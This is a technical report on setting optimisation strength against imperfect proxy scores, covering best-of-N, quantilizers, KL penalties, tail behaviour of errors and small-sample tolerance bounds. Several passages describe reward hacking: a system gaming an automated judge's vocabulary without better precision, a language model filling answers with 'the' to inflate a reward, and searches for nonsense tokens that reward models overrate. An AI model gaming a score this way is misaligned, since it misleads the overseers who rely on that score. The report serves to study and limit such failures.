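# Choosing how hard to optimise an imperfect score when its error tail is unknown

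## The setting to be chosen and the errors that a small sample misses

Many automated systems choose among possible outputs using a score that only approximates what their operators want. A language model drafts several answers to a medical question, a second model scores each draft, and the system sends the one with the highest score. A protein-design program proposes thousands of sequences and keeps those that a predictor ranks near the top. The operators must decide how hard the system selects, which means how many drafts it compares or how far down the ranking it goes. Selecting too lightly wastes information in the score, but selecting too hard can fill the output with the score's mistakes. The best setting is somewhere in between, and it depends on errors so rare that a modest batch of checked outputs will usually contain none.

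### The score, the error and the controls

The number that the system optimises is the *proxy score*, U. The *true value*, V, is how good an output really is. Expert review or a long test can establish it for a few outputs, but not for all of them. The *error*, X, is the proxy score minus the true value, so U = V + X, and a positive error means that the score is too high. For language models, the proxy score often comes from a *reward model*, a trained model whose scores are meant to predict human judgement or correctness.

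*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identifies defects and has an automated judge assess its rationales. A revised prompt, which had the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of outputs with an approved rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The *base policy* is the unoptimised or trusted distribution of outputs that the system starts from. The *tail* of a distribution contains its rare extreme values, and the tail that matters here is that of the error. The *operating point* is the chosen setting of whatever parameter controls how hard the system optimises or how readily it acts.

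In *best-of-N* selection, the setting to be chosen is N, the number of candidates. The system draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If u is an output's score percentile under the base policy, written as a fraction, then the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64 about half the winners come from above the 99th percentile.

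A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top share q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by score. The choice of q controls how hard it optimises. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches full optimisation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

Both rules move probability from some outputs to others, so an operator can also directly limit how much probabilities change. The *likelihood ratio* of an output is its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer keeps this ratio at or below 1/q. For best-of-N, the density above never exceeds N. Keeping the top 1% and taking the best of 100 therefore both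 cap the ratio at 100. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this cap as the setting to adjust.

The *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio over the optimised policy's outputs, and many training methods limit or penalise it. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N−1)/N, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. At N = 100 this bound is about 3.6, while a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 (own arithmetic). A limit on the ratio also limits the KL divergence, but the reverse isn't true, because the average can stay small while a few outputs become hundreds of times more likely.

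Other systems act only when the score exceeds an acceptance threshold, and otherwise do nothing or ask a person. For a fixed base policy, setting this threshold is equivalent to setting the quantilizer's share, since every threshold lets through some share of the outputs.

Prinster and colleagues observe that the user wants an outcome, such as a failure rate below some tolerance, while the available algorithms take settings for divergence or penalty weights. Without a principled way to translate the desired outcome into those settings, the user has to find them by trial and error, and each trial uses up data.

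### The winner's curse

The highest of several imperfect scores is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, an output reaches the top of a ranking partly by being good and partly by having an error in its favour. Even if the errors average zero over all outputs, they therefore average above zero among the top-ranked ones.

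Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decision analysis, using three options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of one. If the three options are equally good, the estimate for the best-looking one exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to that paper, put the average excess at 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and at 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-unit case because of a mistake in the simulation.

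Selection can make a change look better than it is even with a single candidate, if that candidate has to pass a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change whose true effect is a loss of e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. The error averages zero over all measurements, but about 1.53e over the positive ones, which lead the system to accept the change. When accepted, the change therefore looks on average like a gain of roughly half of e, although it is a loss of e.

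Harder selection can improve the chosen outputs even as their scores become more inflated. Suppose that V and X are independent and both standard normal. The best of 10 outputs then has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09; for the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77 (own arithmetic). The overstatement grows by more than half, but the extra candidates still raise the true value. Wahi gives a simpler case: a score that is too high by the same constant everywhere ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-N selection cannot cause a loss, however large N is. The operator needs to know whether the true value of the selected outputs is still rising, which cannot be determined from the size of the overstatement.

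The winner's curse also applies when the operator picks the setting. An operator who estimates the performance of twenty settings on one dataset and deploys the one that looks best has selected the maximum of twenty noisy estimates. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the winner's observed performance is biased upwards and that standard measures of uncertainty are then invalid. Prinster and colleagues likewise point out that choosing the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

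### A glitch in one output of a thousand

A small example shows how a rare error can determine which setting to choose. The numbers are this report's own arithmetic, not taken from any source. The true value of the base policy's outputs follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy score equals the true value for 999 outputs in 1,000. A glitch adds 100 points to the score of the remaining one, which is selected regardless of quality. The system picks at random from the top-scoring share of outputs.

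| Share kept | Glitched outputs among those kept | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Mean true value without any glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.74 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 10% | 12.43 | 2.43 | 2.67 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 51.68 | 1.68 | 3.17 |
| 0.1% | 100% | about 100 | about 0 | 3.37 |

Narrowing the share discards the lowest-scoring outputs in the kept group. The glitched outputs all score at the top, so they stay. Until the share reaches about 0.85%, the discarded outputs are worse than the average of those kept, so the mean true value rises, to about 2.44. Below that share, the discarded outputs are better than the average and glitches make up more of what remains, so the mean true value falls. At 0.1% only glitches remain, and their average true value is that of a random draw from the base policy. The mean proxy score rises throughout. Khalaf and colleagues use the term *hacking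 threshold* for such a turning point, after which the true value falls while the score keeps rising.

Suppose the operator does not know about the glitch and pays experts to find the true value of 60 outputs from the base policy. The chance that none of the 60 is glitched is 0.999^60, or about 94%. In that case, score and true value agree on all 60. The operator would see the same data if there were no glitch, and then the best share would be as small as possible. The 60 labels are therefore equally compatible with a best share near 1% and with one a thousand times smaller. If the operator assumes the smaller share, the resulting setting will be no better than the base policy.

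The other 6% of the time, the sample is not much better. One glitch among 60 suggests a rate of 1 in 60, about seventeen times the real one. An operator who believed that estimate would keep the top 7.6% and get a mean true value of about 1.86, well short of 2.44. Relying on the sample can therefore lead to optimising too little, but it leads to optimising too hard far more often.

### Three kinds of ignorance

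Part of the problem is that 60 labels are too few. Around 700 would give an even chance of catching at least one glitch, and 5,000 would contain about five. Unlabelled scores are easy to collect, and in this example scoring 100,000 outputs would show a suspicious cluster near 100. But a glitch of three points would land among scores that good outputs also reach, so only labels would reveal it. When Gui and colleagues tested predictors of where selection goes wrong on real reward models, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, while statistics that used labelled correctness did very well.

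More labels do not determine the shape of the tail beyond the largest error seen. If the operator labels 5,000 outputs, finds the glitch and fixes it, another fault may still affect one output in a million. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for best-of-N: a defect confined to the top share δ of the ranking stays practically invisible until N is about 1/δ, and a curve that rises over any finite pool of candidates can always decline later. Extra data push the unseen region further out but do not remove it. To set a control that reaches into that region, the operator has to assume something about the tail, for instance that it is light (bounded by some exponential) rather than heavy (shrinking more slowly than every exponential).

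The third gap arises because optimisation changes the distribution of outputs. The operator's labels describe the base policy, where 0.1% of outputs are glitched, but at a 1% share, 10% of the deployed system's outputs are glitched. For pure selection, the operator can calculate this change. Prinster and colleagues use the identity that the average loss under the new policy equals the average, over the base policy, of the loss times the likelihood ratio. An operator can therefore reweight old labels to estimate the risk of a policy that nobody has deployed, provided that the environment stays the same. However, few labels may receive any weight. With 60 labels and a 1% share, the expected number is 0.6.

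Training that updates a model's weights can widen the gap. Best-of-N returns only outputs that the base policy produced, but Wahi notes that training can make behaviour common that was practically unreachable before, so the old sample may contain nothing like it. Wahi also distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from the case where developers repair the evaluator between rounds, which changes the error itself as well as the outputs. Collecting more labels from the base policy would not fix this. Labels from the new policy would, but getting them means running that policy, at least on trial.

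### What caution costs

A *conservative* setting, one that stays closer to the base policy than the unknown best setting, protects against all three gaps to some degree, but it also gives up true value. In the glitch example, keeping the top 10% instead of the top 1% lowers the mean true value from 2.43 to 1.74, a loss of 28%. Had there been no glitch, an operator who kept the top 10% as a precaution would have forgone nearly half the mean true value of the top 0.1% (own arithmetic).

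Carey saw this drawback of caution in a simulated hopping robot. The true objective combined distance with time upright, and the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward. Fully optimising the proxy produced a robot that leaned over and fell. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating the human demonstrations, and the more cautious ones gained little. In two other environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

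In the example, optimising too hard does more damage than optimising too little. Selecting the top 10% instead of the top 1% lowers the mean true value by 0.69, while selecting the top 0.1% lowers it by the whole 2.43. The damage would be greater if glitched outputs were harmful, rather than merely ordinary as the example assumes. The mean true value would then fall below the base policy's, and only the severity of the harm would limit how far. This asymmetry is a good reason to err on the side of caution, but it doesn't determine how cautious to be.

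A restriction can improve the results. In a biomolecular design task, Prinster and colleagues found that a moderate limit on risk did so, because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

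## How the tail of the error decides when more optimisation stops helping

In the glitch example, the true value rose as the system selected harder, reached a peak and then collapsed. With other errors, the true value keeps rising however hard the system selects, or it levels off. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare, and on whether they occur in good outputs or bad ones.

### Normal errors

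Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, both with mean zero. An output with proxy score u then has an expected true value of

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

When the error and the true value have equal variances, half of every extra point of score is true value. This is why the best of 10 and the best of 100 in the previous section had true values of half their scores. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, the fraction is a fifth. The fraction is the same at every score, so selecting harder always raises the true value, by that fraction of the gain in score.

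As selection gets stricter, the score gets worse at ranking the outputs that remain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the correlation between score and true value within the top share falls towards zero as that share shrinks, though extremely slowly when all the distributions are normal. A weak correlation among the top-scoring outputs therefore doesn't mean that selection has stopped helping.

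### Where a high score comes from

An output with true value v passes a score threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so the tail of the error determines how much a higher true value raises the chance of passing. The table gives the chance of passing for an output with a true value of 1 divided by the chance for one with a true value of 0 (own arithmetic).

| Error distribution | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
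|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | 310 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.17 |

With normal error, an error of 20 is so much rarer than one of 19 that nearly every output above a high threshold passed with help from its true value. With exponential error, the advantage of good outputs over bad ones stays constant as the threshold rises. With power-law error, that advantage fades, because an error that reaches 19 is quite likely to reach 20 as well. Good and bad outputs then pass high thresholds almost equally often, and the selected group comes to resemble a random draw from the base policy.

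### Heavy-tailed error under selection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this last case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that V and X are independent and that X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them alone. They also assume that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then the expected true value of outputs scoring above t returns to the base policy's average as t grows.

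The proof considers a window of true values around zero that widens slowly as t rises. Inside the window, the ratio in the table is close to 1, so selection hardly changes the distribution of V. The proof then shows that true values outside the window contribute almost nothing. The difficult case is an output that passes because its true value and error are both fairly high, but this is far less likely than a single huge error.

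The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the point where the decline begins. In a simulation of best-of-N, Kwa and colleagues made the standard deviation of the true value twice that of the error in most cases. The true value peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of the six combinations with a lognormal or Student-t error. The sixth combined the lighter-tailed of the two Student-t errors with the heavier-tailed of the two distributions for the true value, and its peak came at around 100,000 candidates.

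El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations show why a score's overall accuracy is a poor guide to when more optimisation stops helping. For a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, they suggest as a rough rule that the selected share should not fall below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half of all outputs. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

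But when the true value also has a power-law tail, an error of the same relative size can stay harmless under much more optimisation. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error had 1/256 of the true value's standard deviation, and the score became harmful only at around one output in four million, whereas the rough rule would have meant stopping at one in 256. If the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs rises towards 1 and there is no decline. The outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and you can't tell that from a correlation measured on ordinary outputs.

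### Why a KL limit does not help

The rules above select on the score directly. Training a language model on human feedback usually instead maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the score is heavy-tailed, by constructing a policy for which it does.

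Choose a number c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, scaling all of them up by the same factor, and scale the rest down to compensate. The outputs above t score at least t and now occur a fraction c/t of the time, so they add at least c to the average score. Writing p for the new probability c/t and q for the old one, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

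As t grows, the second term approaches zero. The first term is at most (c/t) × log(1/q). For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the first term approaches zero too. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 with two score distributions (own arithmetic).

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL, power-law tail 1/t³ | KL, exponential tail with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
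| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the power-law column, the average score rises from 1.5 to about 16.5 in every row, while the divergence falls to nearly zero. A larger c would give a higher score, and the divergence would still vanish. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10, and with a normal tail it would grow without limit.

In the second row, 99.9% of the policy's behaviour is practically unchanged, so the average true value hardly moves unless the remaining 0.1% is extraordinarily good or bad. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach the base policy's average as the divergence approaches zero. They call the combination of an unlimited proxy score and no gain in true value *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops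 being a good measure. The construction also works for language models, since one can reweight whole texts by their scores and then derive the next-token probabilities that produce those texts. The error and the true value don't have to be independent.

This proves that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the dynamics of training, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately produced one case by training a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", while the software adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy score passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, as they note.

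### Light-tailed error that is independent of the true value

Kwa and colleagues prove that if we select only scores above a threshold, the true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided three conditions hold. The error must be independent of the true value, the true value must have no upper bound, and the chance of an error above t + 1 must become negligible relative to the chance of one above t as t grows. Normally distributed error meets the last condition.

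Exponential error counts as light-tailed, but the gains from more optimisation still level off. If the true value is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, harder selection raises the expected true value towards 1 and no further (own derivation). El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same plateau when the true value lies between 0 and 1. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when more optimisation is useless, as it is here, and *strong* when it does harm.

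The corresponding theorem for KL penalties, Theorem 4 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, needs corrections to both its statement and its proof. It states that if V and X are light-tailed, V is unbounded and the score has a continuous distribution, then the true value grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The statement omits the assumption that V and X are independent, although the surrounding text requires it, and the claim is false without it. For example, if X = −2V, the score is −V, and optimising it drives the true value down. The proof also assumes its conclusion. It splits the expected true value into two parts at the median score, bounds one part from below by half of the expected true value, and then takes that bound to be infinite.

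A later result supplies a sound argument. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the change in one reward when a system optimises another under a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by a weight proportional to e^(U/β), and the gain in V is the covariance, under the base policy, between V and that weight after scaling it to average 1. If X is independent of V, the weight splits into a factor for V and a factor for X, and the factor for X cancels. What remains is

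E[V] under the optimal policy = E[V·e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)],

with both averages on the right taken over the base policy (own derivation). The error has disappeared. At a given β, the system gets the same true value as it would with a perfect score, though it moves further from the base policy to get it. As β shrinks, the right-hand side climbs towards the upper limit of V, so Theorem 4 holds once independence is added, provided that the averages of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β) are finite for every β. Exponential error fails that proviso, since for small β no optimal policy exists.

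Even a sound guarantee about the limit may be of little use in practice. In the glitch example, no error exceeded 100, so the tail was as light as possible, and the glitches were independent of the true value. Harder selection still brought the mean true value down to about zero. The mean eventually recovers, because the score ranks the glitched outputs correctly among themselves, but it passes its earlier peak only when the system keeps fewer than about one output in 53,000 (own arithmetic).

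### When the error depends on the true value

Real errors are rarely independent of quality. For example, a reward model may judge ordinary answers well but strange ones unreliably. It is not enough to replace independence with the weaker assumption that the error averages zero and is light-tailed at every level of true value.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value, V, is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. Outputs with high true values therefore have perfectly accurate scores. Even so, very high scores mostly come from outputs with V between −1 and 1. A score of 10 is much more likely to come from an error of five standard deviations than from a true value of 10.

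The limiting true value is 1, not 0 as the paper states. Within the noisy band, outputs near the top edge need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, so as the threshold rises they make up nearly all of the outputs that pass. The expected true value is 0.74 among outputs scoring above 1, falls to 0.32 among those above 4, and then climbs slowly towards 1 (own arithmetic). The paper's main point still holds, because the true value would have grown without limit if the error variance were the same at every level of V. If the noisy band runs from −2 to −1 instead, the limit is −1, which is below the base policy's average, even though the error is still unbiased and light-tailed.

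Dependence between the true value V and the error X can also make expected true value fall as the score rises when both are normal. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, the expected true value at score u is u × (var(V) + cov(V, X)) / var(U). The slope is negative when the covariance is below −var(V), which is possible only if the error varies more than the true value. With standard deviations of 1 for V and 2 for X and a correlation of −0.75, expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score (own arithmetic). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, assume that the true value varies more than the error when they treat normal variables.

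Majka and El-Mhamdi also study an example where the true value is exponentially distributed, with a minimum of zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the true value is small. Optimising the score then drives the true value to zero. In this example, the true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when error and true value are linked.

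Harder optimisation can lower the expected true value without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but with a somewhat thicker tail where the true value is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value goes to minus infinity. An operator who checked the mean and variance of the error at each level of true value would find nothing wrong.

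### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one from OpenAssistant based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because one outlier suggested a heavy tail, while the Hill estimator, which gauges a tail's thickness from the largest observations, was consistent with a light one.

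Random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would have produced it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), but its average score would rise by only 0.019. The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match the figures used to calculate it. Keeping only the top-scoring 1.6 outputs in a million would produce the same divergence (own arithmetic). Occasionally using an extremely high-scoring output works well when the tail is heavy, but here it raises the average score very little for that much divergence, at least with the sequences this search found among more than 10^2000 possible ones.

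Both reward models date from 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, still describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained a small model to find token patterns, including nonsensical ones, that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores highly. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly thicker than a normal distribution's. The Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The thicker tail is only limited evidence of a heavy one, because a tail can be thicker than normal and still be light. The theorems also concern scores under the base policy, whereas these scores came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

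Zhang and colleagues also created heavy tails artificially, by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training, which didn't happen with the original proxy scores. The transformation leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so it would have had no effect on best-of-N or on a quantilizer. Likewise, squashing a heavy-tailed score into a bounded range can make a KL penalty work better, but it can't improve a rule that uses only the ranking.

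All these measurements describe the score, but the theorems about selection concern the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the error X and the true value V would have to cancel in their sum, the score U. They could plausibly cancel if a few outputs are disastrous and the reward model gives them ordinary scores. V then has a heavy lower tail and X a matching upper tail, but U looks light-tailed, so no number of unlabelled scores would reveal the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility for algorithms that pass their tests and do great damage once deployed.

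A light tail does not show that optimisation is safe. Researchers have seen true performance fall as optimisation of a reward model continues, even though the tails Kwa and colleagues measured looked light. They attribute the fall to a dependence between error and true value.

### What this implies for a setting

An operator cannot tell from a limit on the KL divergence alone how far the true value could fall. If the true value has a heavy lower tail, the construction above can be applied to that tail, and any KL limit, however small, allows policies that are arbitrarily harmful on average.

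Knowing how thick the tail is makes it possible to bound the effect of optimisation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound for rewards that are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². A policy with KL divergence K can raise the average of such a reward by at most √(2σ²K). Applying the same inequality to −V limits how far the average true value can fall, and applying it to X limits how much the average error can grow. Neither bound requires V and X to be independent, and both hold for every policy with a KL divergence of at most K, including one that deliberately exploits the score.

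Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of bound to some heavy tails by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large likelihood ratios more severely. Their theorem covers tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ) for any positive θ, but not power laws. The bound rules out unlimited inflation of the score, but it is loose for small policy changes because it stays above zero even when the policy hasn't changed.

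For best-of-N, finite variance is enough to bound the fall in true value. The fall cannot exceed the true value's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-square divergence, which is the average squared distance of the likelihood ratio from 1 under the base policy. Mroueh shows that this divergence is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for best-of-N, so at N = 100 the true value can fall by at most 7.0 standard deviations. If the operator also knows that V has normal-type tails with the same σ, the KL bound reduces this to 2.7 (own arithmetic). Finite variance gives no bound for an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence.

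Settings based on these worst cases are very cautious. An operator who was sure the error had normal-type tails and would accept an average loss of half a standard deviation would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.125, but choosing the better of two outputs can already raise it to 0.19.

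## What a small sample can establish about a tail without assuming its shape

The bounds at the end of the previous section require the operator to know the type of tail or the variance in advance. An operator who knows neither can still bound how often large errors occur by labelling some outputs. Bounding the size of those errors, or their average harm, requires a further assumption. All the results below assume that the labelled outputs are independent draws from one distribution.

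### The largest of n draws

The p-quantile of a distribution is the value that a draw stays at or below with probability p. All of n independent draws stay at or below it with probability p^n, so the largest of them exceeds it with probability

1 − p^n.

This holds for any continuous distribution. If the distribution has jumps, the largest draw still reaches the quantile with at least this probability. *Tolerance limits* of this kind go back to a 1941 paper by Wilks. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) reproduces Wilks's general formula. The table gives the smallest n for which the largest draw reaches the quantile with the stated confidence (own arithmetic).

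| Quantile | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An operator who labels 59 outputs can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the base policy's outputs have a larger error than any of those 59. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more labels. Lowering the 5% to 0.5%, at the original 95% confidence, takes about ten times as many.

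Nuclear engineers have used the rule since the German nuclear safety institute introduced it in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes the standard procedure, in which an analyst computes the risk for 59 randomly drawn cases and takes the highest value as the limit. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* criticises this procedure because repeating it often gives a higher limit. By symmetry, a second set of 59 has the higher maximum half the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows 5% of all cases to lie above the limit, but it means the limit is not a worst case.

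An operator who doesn't want to rely on one extreme observation can use the second-largest error instead, but this requires 93 labels rather than 59 (own arithmetic). *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that distribution-free tolerance limits can come only from order statistics, meaning the observations sorted by size. A limit built from the sample's mean and standard deviation would need an assumption about the distribution's shape.

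### When no failure appears

Often the operator can say in advance what counts as a failure, such as an error above three points or an answer that an expert calls dangerous. If the failure rate is r, all n labelled outputs are free of failures with probability (1 − r)^n. After a clean sample, the operator can rule out every rate that would make such a sample less likely than δ. The rates that remain satisfy

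r ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is Wilks's calculation solved for the rate instead of the sample size. If 60 cases contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The operator therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly one in twenty.

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples above 30. For 60 cases it gives 5.0%, which is slightly above the exact bound, and it is never below it. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the exact bound for 60 clean cases rises to 7.4%.

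Whatever the true rate, this procedure gives a correct upper bound in at least 95% of samples. But a clean sample doesn't make it 95% probable that the rate is below 4.9%, because that probability also depends on what the operator believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state those beliefs openly, because an upper bound adopted out of caution can do harm when used in later calculations. In the glitch example, an operator who took 4.9% as the actual glitch rate would keep the top 16% of outputs and get a mean true value of about 1.50, when 2.44 was available (own arithmetic).

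The Bayesian alternative depends heavily on the prior when no failures have been observed. After 60 clean cases, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1.6%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an analyst without information, gives 0.8% (own arithmetic). An operator with good evidence from similar systems should base the prior on it. Without such evidence, the difference between these figures reflects only the choice of prior.

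### When some failures appear

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) extends the reasoning to samples with failures. If k of n cases fail, the upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. For 60 cases at 95% confidence, the bound is 7.7% after one failure (an observed rate of 1.7%) and 10.1% after two (an observed rate of 3.3%; own arithmetic).

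The textbook alternative is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) shows why this fails for rare events. With no failures, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. For the glitch rate of one in a thousand, a nominal 95% interval from 60 labels would contain the true rate only about 6% of the time (own arithmetic).

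According to the same notes, users of standard software should be aware that a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even when no case fails. After 60 cases without a failure, its upper end is therefore 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for a one-sided bound. An operator who needs only an upper bound can allow the whole 5% at that end, but has to decide this before seeing the data.

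Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true failure rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, whatever that rate is. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require intervals with this property. The intervals are usually wider than necessary, because the number of failures can take only whole values, which pushes the actual confidence above the stated level. For an operator worried about rare failures, this extra width is a much smaller problem than the textbook interval, which can be far too narrow when failures are rare.

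### From the base policy to the selected outputs

If the labels come from the base policy, keeping only the top-scoring share q of outputs can multiply the failure rate by up to 1/q. With 60 clean labels, the failure rate could still be as high as 49% when the top 10% is kept. At any share below 4.9%, every kept output could be a failure. The operator would need 5,990 clean base-policy labels to show that at most 5% of the top 1% fail (own arithmetic).

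Labelling only outputs from the kept share requires far fewer expert labels. The operator fixes a score cutoff, draws outputs from the base policy, and sends the experts only those above the cutoff. If the share is 1%, finding 60 outputs to label takes about 6,000 scores, but scores cost little. If all 60 pass, the 4.9% bound applies directly to the selected outputs. In the glitch example, about six of the 60 would be glitched, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.2%, compared with 94% if the 60 labelled outputs came from the base policy without a cutoff (own arithmetic).

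These labels can't justify choosing a stricter share, where glitches may be much more common. If the operator tries several cutoffs and picks the one with the best-looking sample, the winner's curse applies again and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Why means are harder than quantiles

A failure rate doesn't measure how bad each failure is. An operator may instead want to limit the average *loss*, where loss is a number that is higher for worse outputs. This is fundamentally harder, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can change the average by any amount.

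An upper bound B on the mean loss, computed from n labels, is useless if it must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. To see why, let P be any such distribution and M any number. Mixing P with a tiny probability ε of a large enough loss gives a distribution whose mean exceeds M, so B must exceed M in at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples from the mixture. But a sample from the mixture consists entirely of draws from P with probability (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. B must therefore exceed M in at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples from P as well. Since this is true for every M, B is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ under P.

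If a test of whether a mean lies below some value wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when it should reject. Zhu and Duchi (2026) give this result in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, restating an impossibility that Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) explains that this happens because, arbitrarily close to any distribution, there are distributions with every possible mean. Two distributions are close in this sense if they give nearly the same probability to every event.

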